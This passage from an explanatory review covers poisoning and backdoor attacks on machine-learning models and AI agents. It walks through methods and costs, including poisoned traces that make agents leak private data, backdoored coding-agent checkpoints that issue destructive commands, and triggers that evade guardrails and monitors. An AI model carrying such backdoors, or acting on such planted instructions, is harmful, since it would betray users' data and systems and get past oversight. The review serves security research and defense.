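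Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that such simple defenses are usually enough in practice. Many earlier studies let the attacker control at least a fifth of the participants, which in a system of a billion phones would mean compromising at least 200 million. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider about 0.1% a realistic upper limit. Under that limit, even their own improved attacks did little damage when the server used simple defenses such as capping the size of updates.

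Their experiments concern availability attacks, but a backdoor needs much less influence over the model. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) planted backdoors that affect only unusual inputs. Few honest participants have such inputs in their data, so honest updates seldom correct these backdoors, which can also get past several defenses, including caps on update size. Production systems therefore seem well protected against general sabotage by a few participants, but less clearly so against a narrow backdoor.

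A participant who falsifies local data but runs the standard software is a data poisoner by the tests in the first section, although Hallaji and colleagues note that some papers count this as model poisoning. Because the server never receives the samples, it can't sanitize them, and the poisoner has to disguise only the resulting update.

### Tampered training code

Most developers train models with code that other people wrote. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) changed only the part of the code that computes the loss. For each batch of clean examples, the altered code makes copies with the trigger and the attacker's labels, computes a loss on them, and adds it to the ordinary loss. The copies exist only in memory during that step, so the stored dataset stays clean and inspecting it does not reveal the attack.

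The attacker in this scenario never sees the data, the training run or the finished model. The code therefore has to balance the ordinary and adversarial losses by itself. At each step it chooses the α between 0 and 1 that minimizes

‖α ∇L_task + (1 − α) ∇L_adv‖²

If any direction lowers both losses, a small enough step against the combined gradient then lowers both. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used this method to plant backdoors in ImageNet classifiers, with triggers as small as one pixel.

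Changing the training procedure is model-level manipulation, even though the victim runs that procedure on their own machine and data. The attacker has to keep the model accurate and hide the change from anyone who reviews the code. Scanning the finished weights could reveal the backdoor, but a victim who assumes that clean data and in-house training guarantee a clean model has no reason to scan them.

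### The order of the examples

In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) changed only the order in which training used the data, not the examples or the loss.

The one-parameter model shows why order matters. Suppose two honest examples have the same input, 2, but different answers, 6 and 2. The average loss is lowest at θ = 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on an example with the answer y changes θ to 0.2θ + 0.4y. If every pass through the data uses the example with the answer 6 first, θ settles at about 1.33 at the end of each pass. In the opposite order, it settles at about 2.67. More passes don't correct this. With a learning rate of 0.01, the two results are about 1.96 and 2.04, so small steps give the attacker much less control.

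To plant a backdoor, the attacker computes the gradient that a poisoned batch would produce, then searches the clean data for a batch with a similar gradient. This attack only selects among unaltered images, whereas gradient matching, described earlier, alters images until their gradients point in the direction the attacker wants. Shumailov and colleagues could also stop a model from learning, and found that a single badly ordered pass through the data could undo all the model's earlier progress.

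The attacker has to control the component that selects batches, and needs the current model or a surrogate to compute gradients. This too is model-level manipulation, because the attacker changes the training procedure and not the data. There is therefore nothing for data sanitization to remove, and a victim who compares the code's loss function with the published one will find no difference. A developer can block the attack by shuffling the data independently, or expose it by recording the order of the data and checking it against a random seed fixed in advance.

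### Three ways to corrupt an agent

Developers often train an agent on traces, which are records of what another agent observed and did while completing tasks. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares three attacks on this process. In each, the attacker wants the agent to send a user's private information to an outside server when a trigger appears in something the agent reads.

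- With poisoned traces, the attacker slips bad examples into the fine-tuning data.
- With a backdoored base model, the attacker publishes a corrupted checkpoint, which the victim fine-tunes on clean traces.
- With a poisoned environment, the attacker plants instructions on a web page or in a tool's output. The victim's own "teacher" agent obeys them while collecting traces, and the victim then trains a smaller student model on the result.

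The experiments used the benchmarks τ-Bench, which tests customer service agents that call tools, and WebArena, which tests agents that browse websites. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent leaked the data and the share it completed.

| Attack | Benchmark and model | Poison | Attack success | Task success | Task success before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | τ-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | – | 41.7% | 22.6% |
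| Poisoned traces | τ-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | 99.7% | 35.4% | 22.6% |
| Poisoned traces | τ-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 100% | 39.1% | 22.6% |
| Poisoned traces | WebArena, Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 100% | 17.0% | 0.6% |
| Poisoned environment | τ-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | 100% | 43.8% | 22.6% |
| Poisoned environment | WebArena, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3% | 91.7% | 16.3% | 0.6% |

Much smaller amounts of poison also worked. On τ-Bench, with about 4,000 clean traces, 40 poisoned traces had no effect, but the attack succeeded 1% of the time with 80 and 97% of the time with 100. On WebArena, with about 45,000 clean examples, the attack first had some effect at 225 poisoned examples and succeeded 99% of the time at 454. Larger models were no more resistant. With 5% poison on τ-Bench, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and over 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32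 billion.

The wording of the trigger mattered more than its length. At a 5% poisoning rate on WebArena, a 100-token trigger of ordinary prose succeeded 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking trigger of the same length succeeded only 8.4% of the time. Hu and colleagues also found that ordinary strings worked better when they poisoned pretraining data. Raising the poisoning rate to 25% increased the random trigger's success rate to 59% but cut task success from 21.6% to 11.4%, so in this case the poisoner had to sacrifice task performance to make the trigger more reliable.

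Boisvert and colleagues conclude that poisoned agents match clean ones on ordinary tasks, but their figures suggest a small loss when the traces were poisoned. On τ-Bench, all six poisoned versions of the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models completed fewer tasks than the clean version of the same size. Any single gap could be chance (the largest for the 7-billion-parameter model, 6.3 points, has a standard error of about 3.7), but all six are losses. The loss would rarely reveal the attack, though, because the developer sees only that fine-tuning raised task success from 23% to 35% or more.

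### Clean fine-tuning of a backdoored agent

To backdoor the base model, the attacker privately trained it on the same kind of poisoned traces, which made up 50% of the training data for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena. Someone contributing to another developer's dataset could hardly supply half of it. An attacker who publishes a checkpoint can poison any share of the training data, but the backdoor has to survive the victim's fine-tuning.

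The backdoor survived fine-tuning on 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples. Attack success on τ-Bench stayed above 90%. On WebArena it stayed at 100%, even though the clean data came from the same collection that the attacker had poisoned. Task success rose at first, so the agent was learning something from the fine-tuning.

The WebArena result is stronger than the τ-Bench result. On τ-Bench, the clean fine-tuning used a tenth of the learning rate used to plant the backdoor, and two passes through the data instead of five. Only 70 of the clean examples came from the airline tasks used in the test, and the rest were general tool-use examples. The figure for the 3-billion-parameter model is also hard to reconcile with a separate test, in which a model poisoned at the same 50% rate leaked data in only 55% of airline tasks before any clean fine-tuning.

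Kurita and colleagues weakened their backdoor in a text classifier by fine-tuning the model at a higher learning rate, and an agent's developer might be able to weaken a backdoor the same way. The clean examples used here were a mild countermeasure, and none of them contradicted the link between the trigger and the leak.

### Poisoning the place where data comes from

The poisoned environment is the most unusual of the three attacks because the attacker directly changes neither the dataset nor a model. The victim's own teacher agent produces the bad examples. The attack is still data poisoning, since the attacker influences the model only through its training data and the victim does all the training.

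The attacker therefore has to fool both the teacher and whatever checks the traces. On WebArena, one copy of Llama 3.1 70B wrote a goal to fit each trace, and another judged whether the trace achieved it. A trace in which the agent simply broke down would probably have been discarded. Enough poisoned traces got through, making up 1,242 of the total of about 54,000.

The planted instructions also served as the trigger in the final test, so the model might have obeyed them even without being poisoned, as in ordinary prompt injection, where an attacker hides commands in text that an agent reads. To check, Boisvert and colleagues showed the same instructions to the student model before fine-tuning. It obeyed them in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks, compared with 100% and 92% after fine-tuning. The attack therefore makes an existing weakness much worse and builds it into the model's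 weights.

### Which defenses failed

Four guardrail models (language models trained to flag harmful content) screened the poisoned traces before training, and none caught more than 8% of them. One also flagged 52% of the harmless τ-Bench data, because customer-service records contain many addresses and card numbers.

The guardrails did better in one case, when AprielGuard caught 69% of the poisoned-environment traces on WebArena with no false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues point out that several hundred poisoned traces would remain, more than the 225 that had produced some effect before. But 225 was only the point where the attack began to work, and with a different trigger, so it doesn't show that the remaining traces would plant a reliable backdoor. Their argument is stronger on τ-Bench, where the guardrail with the highest detection rate would have left 158 of 200 poisoned traces, and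 100 had been enough for 97% success in the earlier test.

Guardrails that monitored the agent as it ran lowered attack success on WebArena only from 100% to about 94–95%, and did not lower it on τ-Bench. A detector that looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena. Its baseline for normal behavior came from other data, so it treated ordinary tasks as unusual.

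General-purpose language models gave mixed results as judges of the agent's actions. On WebArena, GPT-5 mini caught every leak with no false alarms, while the larger GPT-5 caught 29%. On τ-Bench, GPT-5 mini caught none and raised false alarms on 89% of harmless cases. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the gap between the benchmarks to context, since agents often have legitimate reasons to send data to a server. The judges' instructions may also have contributed, because they listed attempts to steal data among the things to look for on WebArena but not on τ-Bench.

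### Backdoored checkpoints for coding agents

In *Trained to betray* (2026), Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

Three of the same researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of the checkpoint route. The team fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, so that a trigger in a file or a tool's output makes the agent issue a harmful command. They tried commands that delete the user's work, leak later commands to the attacker, or open the machine to remote control.

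They paired each poisoned trace with a clean copy that lacked the trigger and continued normally, so that the model would learn to react to the trigger and nothing else. If poisoned traces equal a fraction ρ of the clean ones, and each has one such copy, then the share of poison in the whole training set is

ρ / (1 + 2ρ)

which is about 17% for ρ = 25% and 25% for ρ = 50%. On tasks like those in training, the attack succeeded at least 86% of the time at both levels. On unfamiliar code repositories, it succeeded 33–63% of the time at ρ = 25% and 84–95% at ρ = 50%. In tests with one of the commands, it never worked on unfamiliar repositories when ρ was 10% or less.

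With about 2,400 clean traces, ρ = 50% means about 1,200 poisoned ones, twelve times as many as Boisvert and colleagues needed on τ-Bench. Their test tasks closely resembled their training tasks, which probably explains part of the difference. If an attack has to work in unfamiliar settings, it may require so much poisoned data that the attacker's only realistic option is to train the model themselves.

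This attacker does have to maintain the model's performance. The poisoned fine-tuning lowered scores on both coding benchmarks, so Syros and colleagues followed it with a short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. The table shows average scores before the attack, after the backdoor was planted, and after the repair.

| Model | Benchmark | Original | Backdoored | After reinforcement learning |
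|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| 4B | SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| 9B | TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| 9B | SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |

The repair worked for the smaller 4B model and mostly failed for the larger 9B model. Syros and colleagues describe the recovery as nearly complete because they also report scores that exclude runs that hit the time limit. By that measure, the repaired 9B model scores 57.9% on SWE-bench Verified, against 59.2% originally. But an agent that runs out of time still hasn't finished the user's work. The 4B model's gain on TerminalBench-Lite also needs a fairer comparison, since the original model had no extra reinforcement learning and might have improved as much or more with it.

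The repair left the backdoor intact. Attack success went from 94.8% to 96.2% in the 4B model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the 9B model. Boisvert and colleagues had predicted this for training that rewards only completed tasks, because an agent can leak data and still complete its task. The result also matches the language-model experiments described earlier, where backdoors tended to survive training that didn't address the behavior they produced.

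The attack is easier to spot in the agent's reasoning, the text a model writes before it acts, because the models learned from the poisoned traces to mention the trigger there. When Syros and colleagues removed these mentions from the training data, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar repositories fell to 1% in the 4B model and zero in the 9B model. Anyone who read the reasoning could therefore catch the attack in progress, even if the final reply mentioned only the user's task. This protection may not last, because other researchers have trained backdoored models whose reasoning looks harmless.

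A tester can also miss the backdoor by running the model in the wrong software. The researchers planted the backdoor using traces from Claude Code, a program that lets a model act as a coding agent. It succeeded 91–97% of the time in Claude Code, but 74–77% in Pi and 37–63% in Codex, two similar programs. They then made a version that reacts to the trigger only when a tool specific to Claude Code is available. This version succeeded 63% of the time in the 4B model and 95% in the 9B model, and never when they removed the tool or switched to Pi.

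### A malicious sparring partner

In reinforcement learning, an attack can also pass from one model to another, because developers sometimes train an agent against other agents they downloaded. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes an attack in which the downloaded agent is malicious. It takes only legitimate actions, but it behaves so that the agent in training is rewarded for bad habits. By corrupting 3% of the training data this way, the attacker planted a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time at best and cut the victim's rewards by 80%.

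For the agent in training, this attack is data poisoning, although it resembles model-level manipulation because the attacker supplies a model. The victim never copies that model's parameters, and the victim's agent learns from it only through experience. Scanning the agent's starting weights would therefore not reveal the attack.

### Data written by an altered model

Developers increasingly train language models on text that other models wrote. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that such text can carry traits unrelated to its content. They gave a "teacher" model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list, then fine-tuned a "student" on the rest. The student named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterward.

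Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. When earlier training had made the teacher model broadly malicious, students trained on numbers it generated sometimes gave malicious answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations.

The effect depends on the teacher and student having the same starting model, or very similar ones. When Cloud and colleagues used a student from a different model family, the trait generally didn't transfer. They also prove a result that helps explain this. Suppose that both models start from parameters θ₀, and that the teacher then takes a small training step d that lowers some loss L_T, such as a loss for not liking owls:

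d = −ε∇L_T(θ₀)

The student now learns to imitate the teacher's outputs on some inputs, which can be about anything. For a small step, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is the matrix of slopes that shows how each output responds to each parameter. With squared error as the loss, one step of imitation with learning rate η changes the student's parameters by

s = ηJᵀJd

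The dot product of the two changes is s · d = η‖Jd‖², which can't be negative, so the student moves in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it. Because d points down the slope of L_T, the student's step also lowers L_T or leaves it unchanged, even if no training example is related to owls.

If the student starts from different parameters, it has a different J, so the same outputs no longer correspond to the same change in parameters and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also covers only one small step of imitating the teacher's exact outputs. The experiments used many steps on sampled text, so the proof helps explain the effect but does not predict how strong it will be.

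An attacker could use this by altering a model, having it write useful-looking data, and publishing only the data. This is data poisoning by the tests in the first section, because the victim receives samples and does all the training. The attacker alters the teacher only to produce those samples. The German-speaking backdoor that Clarke and colleagues hid in lists of numbers has this form and shows that such data can also carry a trigger.

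Screening the content does little against such an attack, because a reader couldn't point to the trait anywhere in it. The attacker's main problem is knowing which model the victim will start from. Many developers fine-tune the same few open models, so a guess may be enough. A developer can prevent the match between models that the attack relies on by recording which model wrote each dataset and training a student from a different family.

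## What each kind of attack costs

An attacker who hides a trait in lists of numbers can produce the lists cheaply, but the attack fails if the victim starts from a different model. Researchers mostly report what is easy to measure, such as dollars and hours. An attacker may also need access to the data or the model, knowledge of the victim, and samples. The attack may reduce the model's performance, it risks exposure, and a failed attempt may have to be repeated.

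### Who pays for the training

A data poisoner leaves the training to the victim, which saves an enormous amount of computation. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model with N parameters on D tokens takes about

6ND

arithmetic operations. The largest models that Hu and colleagues poisoned had 4 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, which comes to 2.4 × 10²¹ operations. A graphics processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 69 days for one such run. A real poisoner would pay for none of it.

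But a poisoner who doesn't pay for training also can't control it or check the result. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the model's design, the clean data, the training settings or the software the agent will run in. The attacker could test the poison on their own model, but would have to pay to train it, and the test might not resemble the real run. Banerjee, who researches threats to the integrity of AI systems, calls poisoning pretraining data a "spray and pray" tactic. The attacker can't be sure the poison will survive the developer's filters, be selected for training or have the intended effect. Later training may also remove whatever the model learned from it.

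An attacker who alters a model does the work themselves, but usually starts from a model that another developer has already trained. By the same rule of thumb, the processor above would take about a minute to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter model on a million tokens. The attacker can then test the model, fix any problems, and publish only a version that works. The automated editor that Liu and colleagues tested repaired most of its side effects this way, whereas a poisoner would not have known about them.

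Hu and colleagues got very different results when they repeated the same attack on some models. This variation affects how to read reported success rates, because an attacker with their own checkpoint could train several and release the best one, while a poisoner has to accept the result of the victim's run.

### Renting a place in the training data

Most research on poisoning assumes the attacker has already placed samples in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker would get them there and what it would cost.

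The maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years later. In the meantime, some of the domains that host the images expire, and anyone can buy them. The new owner can then serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

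"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of captioned images, for $60 a year by buying expired domains that had hosted the images. The estimate uses a domain registrar's prices from July 2023. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images, at roughly a seventh of a cent each. The attacker can't change the captions, because they are published with the list of image links.

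The $60 buys control of images but doesn't guarantee a successful attack. Carlini and colleagues chose images whose captions suited the attack, from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. They replaced 1,000 of these images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the target image 60% of the time. A second attack, which aimed to make a filter for explicit content flag a harmless image, succeeded more than 90% of the time. The poisoned images were only 0.00025% of the dataset, far less than $60 could buy, but $1,000 is a fairer estimate of the budget for these attacks because they needed images with suitable captions.

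The attack also requires people to keep downloading the dataset, because copies downloaded before the attacker buys the domains are unaffected. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Poisoning a dataset through Wikipedia would take good timing but almost no money. Many language datasets include Wikipedia, and developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia made on a regular schedule, twice a month for the English edition. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit made just before a snapshot would stay in that snapshot permanently.

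### What has changed since 2023

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem and recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file does. Users can then reject any downloaded image whose hash differs from the published one. The maintainers of six datasets adopted these checks, and the researchers supplied a patch for the most popular download tool. Three large datasets published after the paper first appeared had no hashes, and an attacker could have bought at least 0.01% of each for $1,000.

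Hashes protect only users who check them. Two of the older face datasets included hashes, but nearly all the third-party download tools didn't check them. Strict checks also cause honest users to lose images, because websites often resize or recompress them. By August 2022, less than a year after the release of LAION-400M, about 183 million of its 408 million images had changed noticeably, and the researchers found no sign that any of the changes were malicious. A user who insisted on exact matches would have lost at least 45% of the dataset.

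Carlini and colleagues suggested adding Wikipedia's pages to a snapshot in random order, or waiting before adding them so that trusted moderators could undo bad edits. Either defense would make the attack harder without requiring anyone to recognize poisoned text.

The price of poisoning 0.01% of a dataset mattered in 2023 because earlier attacks had needed about that share of the data. Souly and colleagues later found that in language models the number of poisoned samples matters much more than their share, and that 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor. If image models behave the same way, the price of a thousand suitable images would be more informative than the price of 0.01% of a dataset.

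Access to the data used after pretraining is harder to get. Banerjee argues that most of this data comes from private sources, so an attacker needs an insider or has to break into the company. An attacker with that access can study the filters and write poison that passes them, which makes the attack considerably more likely to succeed. An attacker who sells or donates data to the developer may not need to break in, but still has to win the developer's trust.

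### Computing the poison

To make optimized image poisons, an attacker has to obtain or train at least one surrogate model and then adjust the images over many steps, all before the victim's training starts. The amount of computation depends heavily on the method. Poisoning ImageNet takes hours with gradient matching but would take more than a year with the older MetaPoison. Using several surrogates takes more computation, because the attacker has to train each one and compute gradients through all of them.

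An attacker can usually write poisoned text without a surrogate model or gradients. Hu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write theirs. For the declarations, they listed 20 technical fields, 500 topics in each field and 50 styles of document. One document of about 200 tokens for each of the 500,000 combinations comes to about 100 million tokens, which would cost about $1,000 to generate at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. The 420,000 tokens in the 250 gibberish documents would cost about $4 at the same price, and a short program could produce the random part for free.

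The cheaper computation doesn't make text poisoning cheaper overall. An attacker would also have to publish half a million documents where a developer would collect them, and make sure the developer didn't discard them as spam or near-duplicates. Hu and colleagues inserted their poison directly into FineWeb, an already filtered collection of web text, so their results don't account for these steps.

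### Altering a model for under $100

In July 2026, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear altered an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, in about an hour for less than $100. Paxton-Fear is a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and also works for Semgrep, which makes tools for finding flaws in code (TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026).

In the demonstration described in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* (Antipov, 2026), Paxton-Fear first fine-tuned the model to write code in a different style. The model kept to the new style even when told directly to return to the old one. Paxton-Fear then trained it on ten examples of code with a security flaw. Afterward it regularly wrote code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely, including for new requests and in subject areas the examples hadn't covered.

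Antipov calls this a backdoor but doesn't mention a trigger. If the model wrote flawed code in response to ordinary requests, it had no backdoor in the sense used here, and a user who reviewed the code it wrote could find the flaw. The attack used training examples, but it was model-level manipulation because Paxton-Fear controlled the training and would have supplied finished weights to any victim. The ten examples are also weak evidence of how many a data poisoner would need, since a poisoner's examples have to compete with everything else in the victim's dataset.

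*This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) gives the same price and time. These are news reports of Paxton-Fear's own test, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the result. Antipov gives no success rate and no scores on other tasks, so it is hard to judge the quality of the altered model that the $100 bought.

Other demonstrations suggest that the price is realistic. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how one person altered models on a single graphics processor, taking between 14 minutes and a few hours for each. When asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, the models inserted malicious code every time. They behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried. According to slabb, in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, the security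 company ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 on a 7-billion-parameter model that stole credentials when it encountered a trigger phrase. Liu and colleagues' editing sessions cost under $2 each, though for smaller models and a simpler backdoor.

Antipov also describes a test by David Kaplan, who leads AI security at Origin. Kaplan built a model that stole data while working on drug development, sending it out through an email tool without telling the user. Such an attack needs a victim who works in the right field and gives the model access to email, which limits the number of useful targets.

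### Getting the checkpoint adopted

A malicious checkpoint has no effect until somebody uses it. The original developer already offers a free model with a well-known name, so an attacker has to give people a reason to download a stranger's version. The attacker could fine-tune the model to beat the original in a niche and advertise the scores. This takes development work, clean training data and perhaps months of building a reputation, any of which could cost far more than $100.

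Some users do download altered models from strangers. Harabor, Ye and colleagues report in *Ghost Hunt* that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has changed the weights so that the model no longer refuses requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and some have been downloaded millions of times. This demand could save an attacker much of the work of promoting a model. Abliteration also helps hide an attack, because users expect the weights to differ from the original, so a comparison between the two would not show that anything else was wrong. But a new upload would compete with thousands of others, and the number of downloads for the most popular models is a poor guide to how many it would get.

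An attacker with access to the developer's servers doesn't have to persuade anyone to adopt a poisoned model. Banerjee describes a model swap, in which the attacker replaces the legitimate weights with a poisoned version that every customer then uses. Training the replacement may be cheap, but breaking into a well-defended company is expensive, and the company can detect the swap by regularly checking the weights' hash against a trusted one.

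To flip bits in a model, the attacker has to run software on the machine that holds it and map the weak spots in that machine's memory. A map of one machine doesn't apply to another. Renting time on a shared server may cost only a few dollars, but it doesn't ensure that the attacker's software will run on the same physical machine as the victim's model. No published price for altering a checkpoint includes the expense of gaining this access or mapping the memory.

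### Exposure and second attempts

A poisoner leaves evidence in places the victim or an outsider can search. Buying an expired domain changes its ownership record, and Carlini and colleagues used such records to look for real attacks. Banerjee suggests that a developer who has kept a reliable copy of the training data could run all of it through the finished model and watch for bad behavior. This could reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. By the usual rule of thumb, running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token and training takes six, so the check would need about a third as much compute as one pass of training. Few developers are likely to run it without a reason for suspicion.

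The risk of exposure therefore depends on how much work victims will put into checking their data. *SAGE* notes that people have to examine each image carefully to verify that it is clean, so the work grows in proportion to the number of images. *SAGE* lists defenses that need between 100 and 10,000 verified images. At one minute each, 10,000 would take about 167 hours. The checking must also be accurate, since a single poisoned image among the 100 supposedly clean ones made one of these defenses perform worse than chance.

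A published checkpoint is evidence too, and anyone can examine it with tools that didn't exist when the attacker released it. However, Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out that analysts can use an ordinary program's compiled file to work out everything the program does, but have no comparable method for a model's weights.

Banerjee considers direct changes to weights a lower priority than poisoned data because such changes are fairly easy to detect, but the examples are crude. Setting many weights to zero is obvious on inspection, and adding random noise raises the loss well above the values that developers record with each saved checkpoint. The dormant-neuron edits of Zeng and colleagues hardly changed the model's ordinary predictions, so a check of the loss could miss them. A hash would catch them, but only if the developer had a trusted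 one to compare it with. Banerjee also suspects that some developers are moving too fast to make such checks.

An attacker with write access to their own copy of a model can change it and test it again within minutes if an attack fails. A failure after release is worse, because users who have found a backdoor will avoid the account that published it, and the attacker has to build a new reputation. A poisoner who fails has to wait for the next download, snapshot or training run, and may never learn what went wrong. But the same poison can also have more chances to work without further work or spending. A bought domain serves the same images to everyone who downloads the dataset that year, and an edit captured in a Wikipedia snapshot reaches everyone who later uses that snapshot.

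The effects of a successful attack may not last. Souly and colleagues found that continued pretraining on clean data somewhat weakened a backdoor. Bit flips last only until the victim reloads the model from its file, and the attacker then has to repeat the attack.

### How the costs grow with the model

If the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant, the cost of writing them doesn't increase with the size of the model. The cost of rehearsing the attack increases very quickly. With about 20 training tokens per parameter, D equals 20N, and one full training run takes

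6N × 20N = 120N²

operations. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore costs a hundred times as much to rehearse on. For 13 billion parameters, a single run would take the processor from the earlier example more than a year and a half. A poisoner who targets a frontier model can afford to test only on much smaller ones, and has to hope that the results carry over.

The results of Hu and colleagues and of Graf and colleagues, described earlier, disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable or less.

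The cost of altering a model grows more slowly with its size. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples takes 6N operations per token, so a model ten times as large costs about ten times as much, plus the price of hardware with enough memory to hold it. Larger models may need fewer examples. Antipov reports that Paxton-Fear found them easier to alter than small ones, but one informal test is weak evidence. The cost of preserving performance follows no clear pattern. In the *Kerkoporta* experiments, a round of reinforcement learning repaired most of the damage to the smaller model but little of the damage to the larger one.

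When the victim's model is larger, an attacker using image poisons mainly spends more on surrogates. Smaller surrogates may save money, but poisons often transfer badly between models of different designs. For bit flips, a larger model has more weights to search but doesn't necessarily need more flips, as the three-flip attack on Llama 3 showed.

The table compares the costs of four attacks.

| Cost | Poisoned web text | Optimized image poisons | Altered checkpoint | Bit flips in memory |
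|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Pages the developer will collect | Images the developer will collect | Users willing to download it, or a way into the developer's servers | Software running on the victim's machine |
| Knowledge of the victim | Very little | Enough to choose good surrogates | All the weights, but not the user's later fine-tuning | The weights and their location in memory |
| Samples | 250 documents for gibberish, far more for harder behaviors | Often 0.05–1% of the training set | From none to several thousand, all private | Usually a small set for computing gradients |
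| Attacker's computation | Writing the text | Hours or more, plus the surrogates | Minutes to hours | A search for the right bits, plus mapping the memory |
| Lost performance | Usually too little to notice | Usually too little to notice | Varies, but the attacker can measure and reduce it | The goal in sabotage, otherwise something to limit |
| Exposure | The text stays in the dataset | The images stay in the dataset, but are hard to recognize | The file stays open to later scanners | The saved file shows no change |
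| Second attempt | Wait for another training run | Wait for another training run | Retrain in minutes, but rebuild trust if users found the first | Repeat after each reload |

### A simple estimate

To combine these costs, let C be everything the attacker spends on one attempt, including access. Let a be the chance that the victim adopts the poisoned data or the altered model, s the chance that it then passes inspection, and w the chance that it works after passing. Each attempt succeeds with probability a·s·w. If every attempt is independent and costs the same, the attacker needs 1/(a·s·w) attempts on average, so the expected spending per success is

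E = C / (a · s · w)

In an example with invented numbers, a poisoner spends $600 per attempt. There is a 30% chance that the developer collects the poison, a 50% chance that it passes the filters, and a 20% chance that it still works after all the training. The attempt therefore has a 3% chance of success, and the expected cost per success is $20,000. Another attacker spends $100 altering a model and $3,500 making it attractive and promoting it. There is a 5% chance that the intended victim adopts the model, an 80% chance that it passes inspection, and a 90% chance that it works. This attempt has a 3.6% chance of success, and the expected cost per success is $100,000.

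Because the numbers are invented, they can show which changes matter but not which attack is cheaper. If altering the model cost nothing, the second attacker would save less than 3%, whereas doubling the chance of adoption would halve the expected cost. For the poisoner, the least certain number is w, and only an expensive rehearsal could improve the estimate.

The estimate treats attempts as independent, but a filter that caught one batch of poison will probably catch the next if the attacker changes nothing. It also leaves out the months a poisoner may wait between attempts and the consequences of being caught. Finally, it counts one victim at a time, although a single poisoned dataset or popular checkpoint can reach many.

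### Do the published prices mean anything?

Skeptics object that the published figures leave out the hardest part of an attack and assume conditions that favor the attacker. Much of the literature supports them. Carlini and colleagues list dozens of papers that simply assume the attacker can modify the training data, and suggest that this gap may help explain why they knew of no real attacks on web-scale datasets. Shejwalkar and colleagues make a similar criticism of research on federated learning. The price of the $100 model is also incomplete, since it covers a working model but not the expense of getting victims to use it.

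The objection is weaker against the attack that uses expired domains. Carlini and colleagues assumed an attacker with little money, little skill and no inside knowledge, and they calculated what the access itself would cost. Their attacker couldn't rewrite the captions, as attackers in earlier work could, but the attack still worked in their simulation. Their cost estimate left out the risk that the downloaded images wouldn't be used, or that the developer's later training would undo the effect.

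Documented incidents are few and hard to interpret. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for domains that had changed both their owner and their images, and the only match belonged to a speculator who served advertisements. Banerjee discusses two possible cases of poisoned pretraining data in language models. The better-supported one was an accident. A researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had posted many prompts on X that bypass models' safety rules, and xAI trained its model Grok 4 on data from X. A short prompt associated with that material could then remove the model's safeguards. Banerjee doesn't explain how anyone knows that the model learned this in training rather than looking it up on X when prompted. If the account is right, the poisoning cost nothing, but it was unplanned, so it doesn't show what a deliberate attempt would cost.

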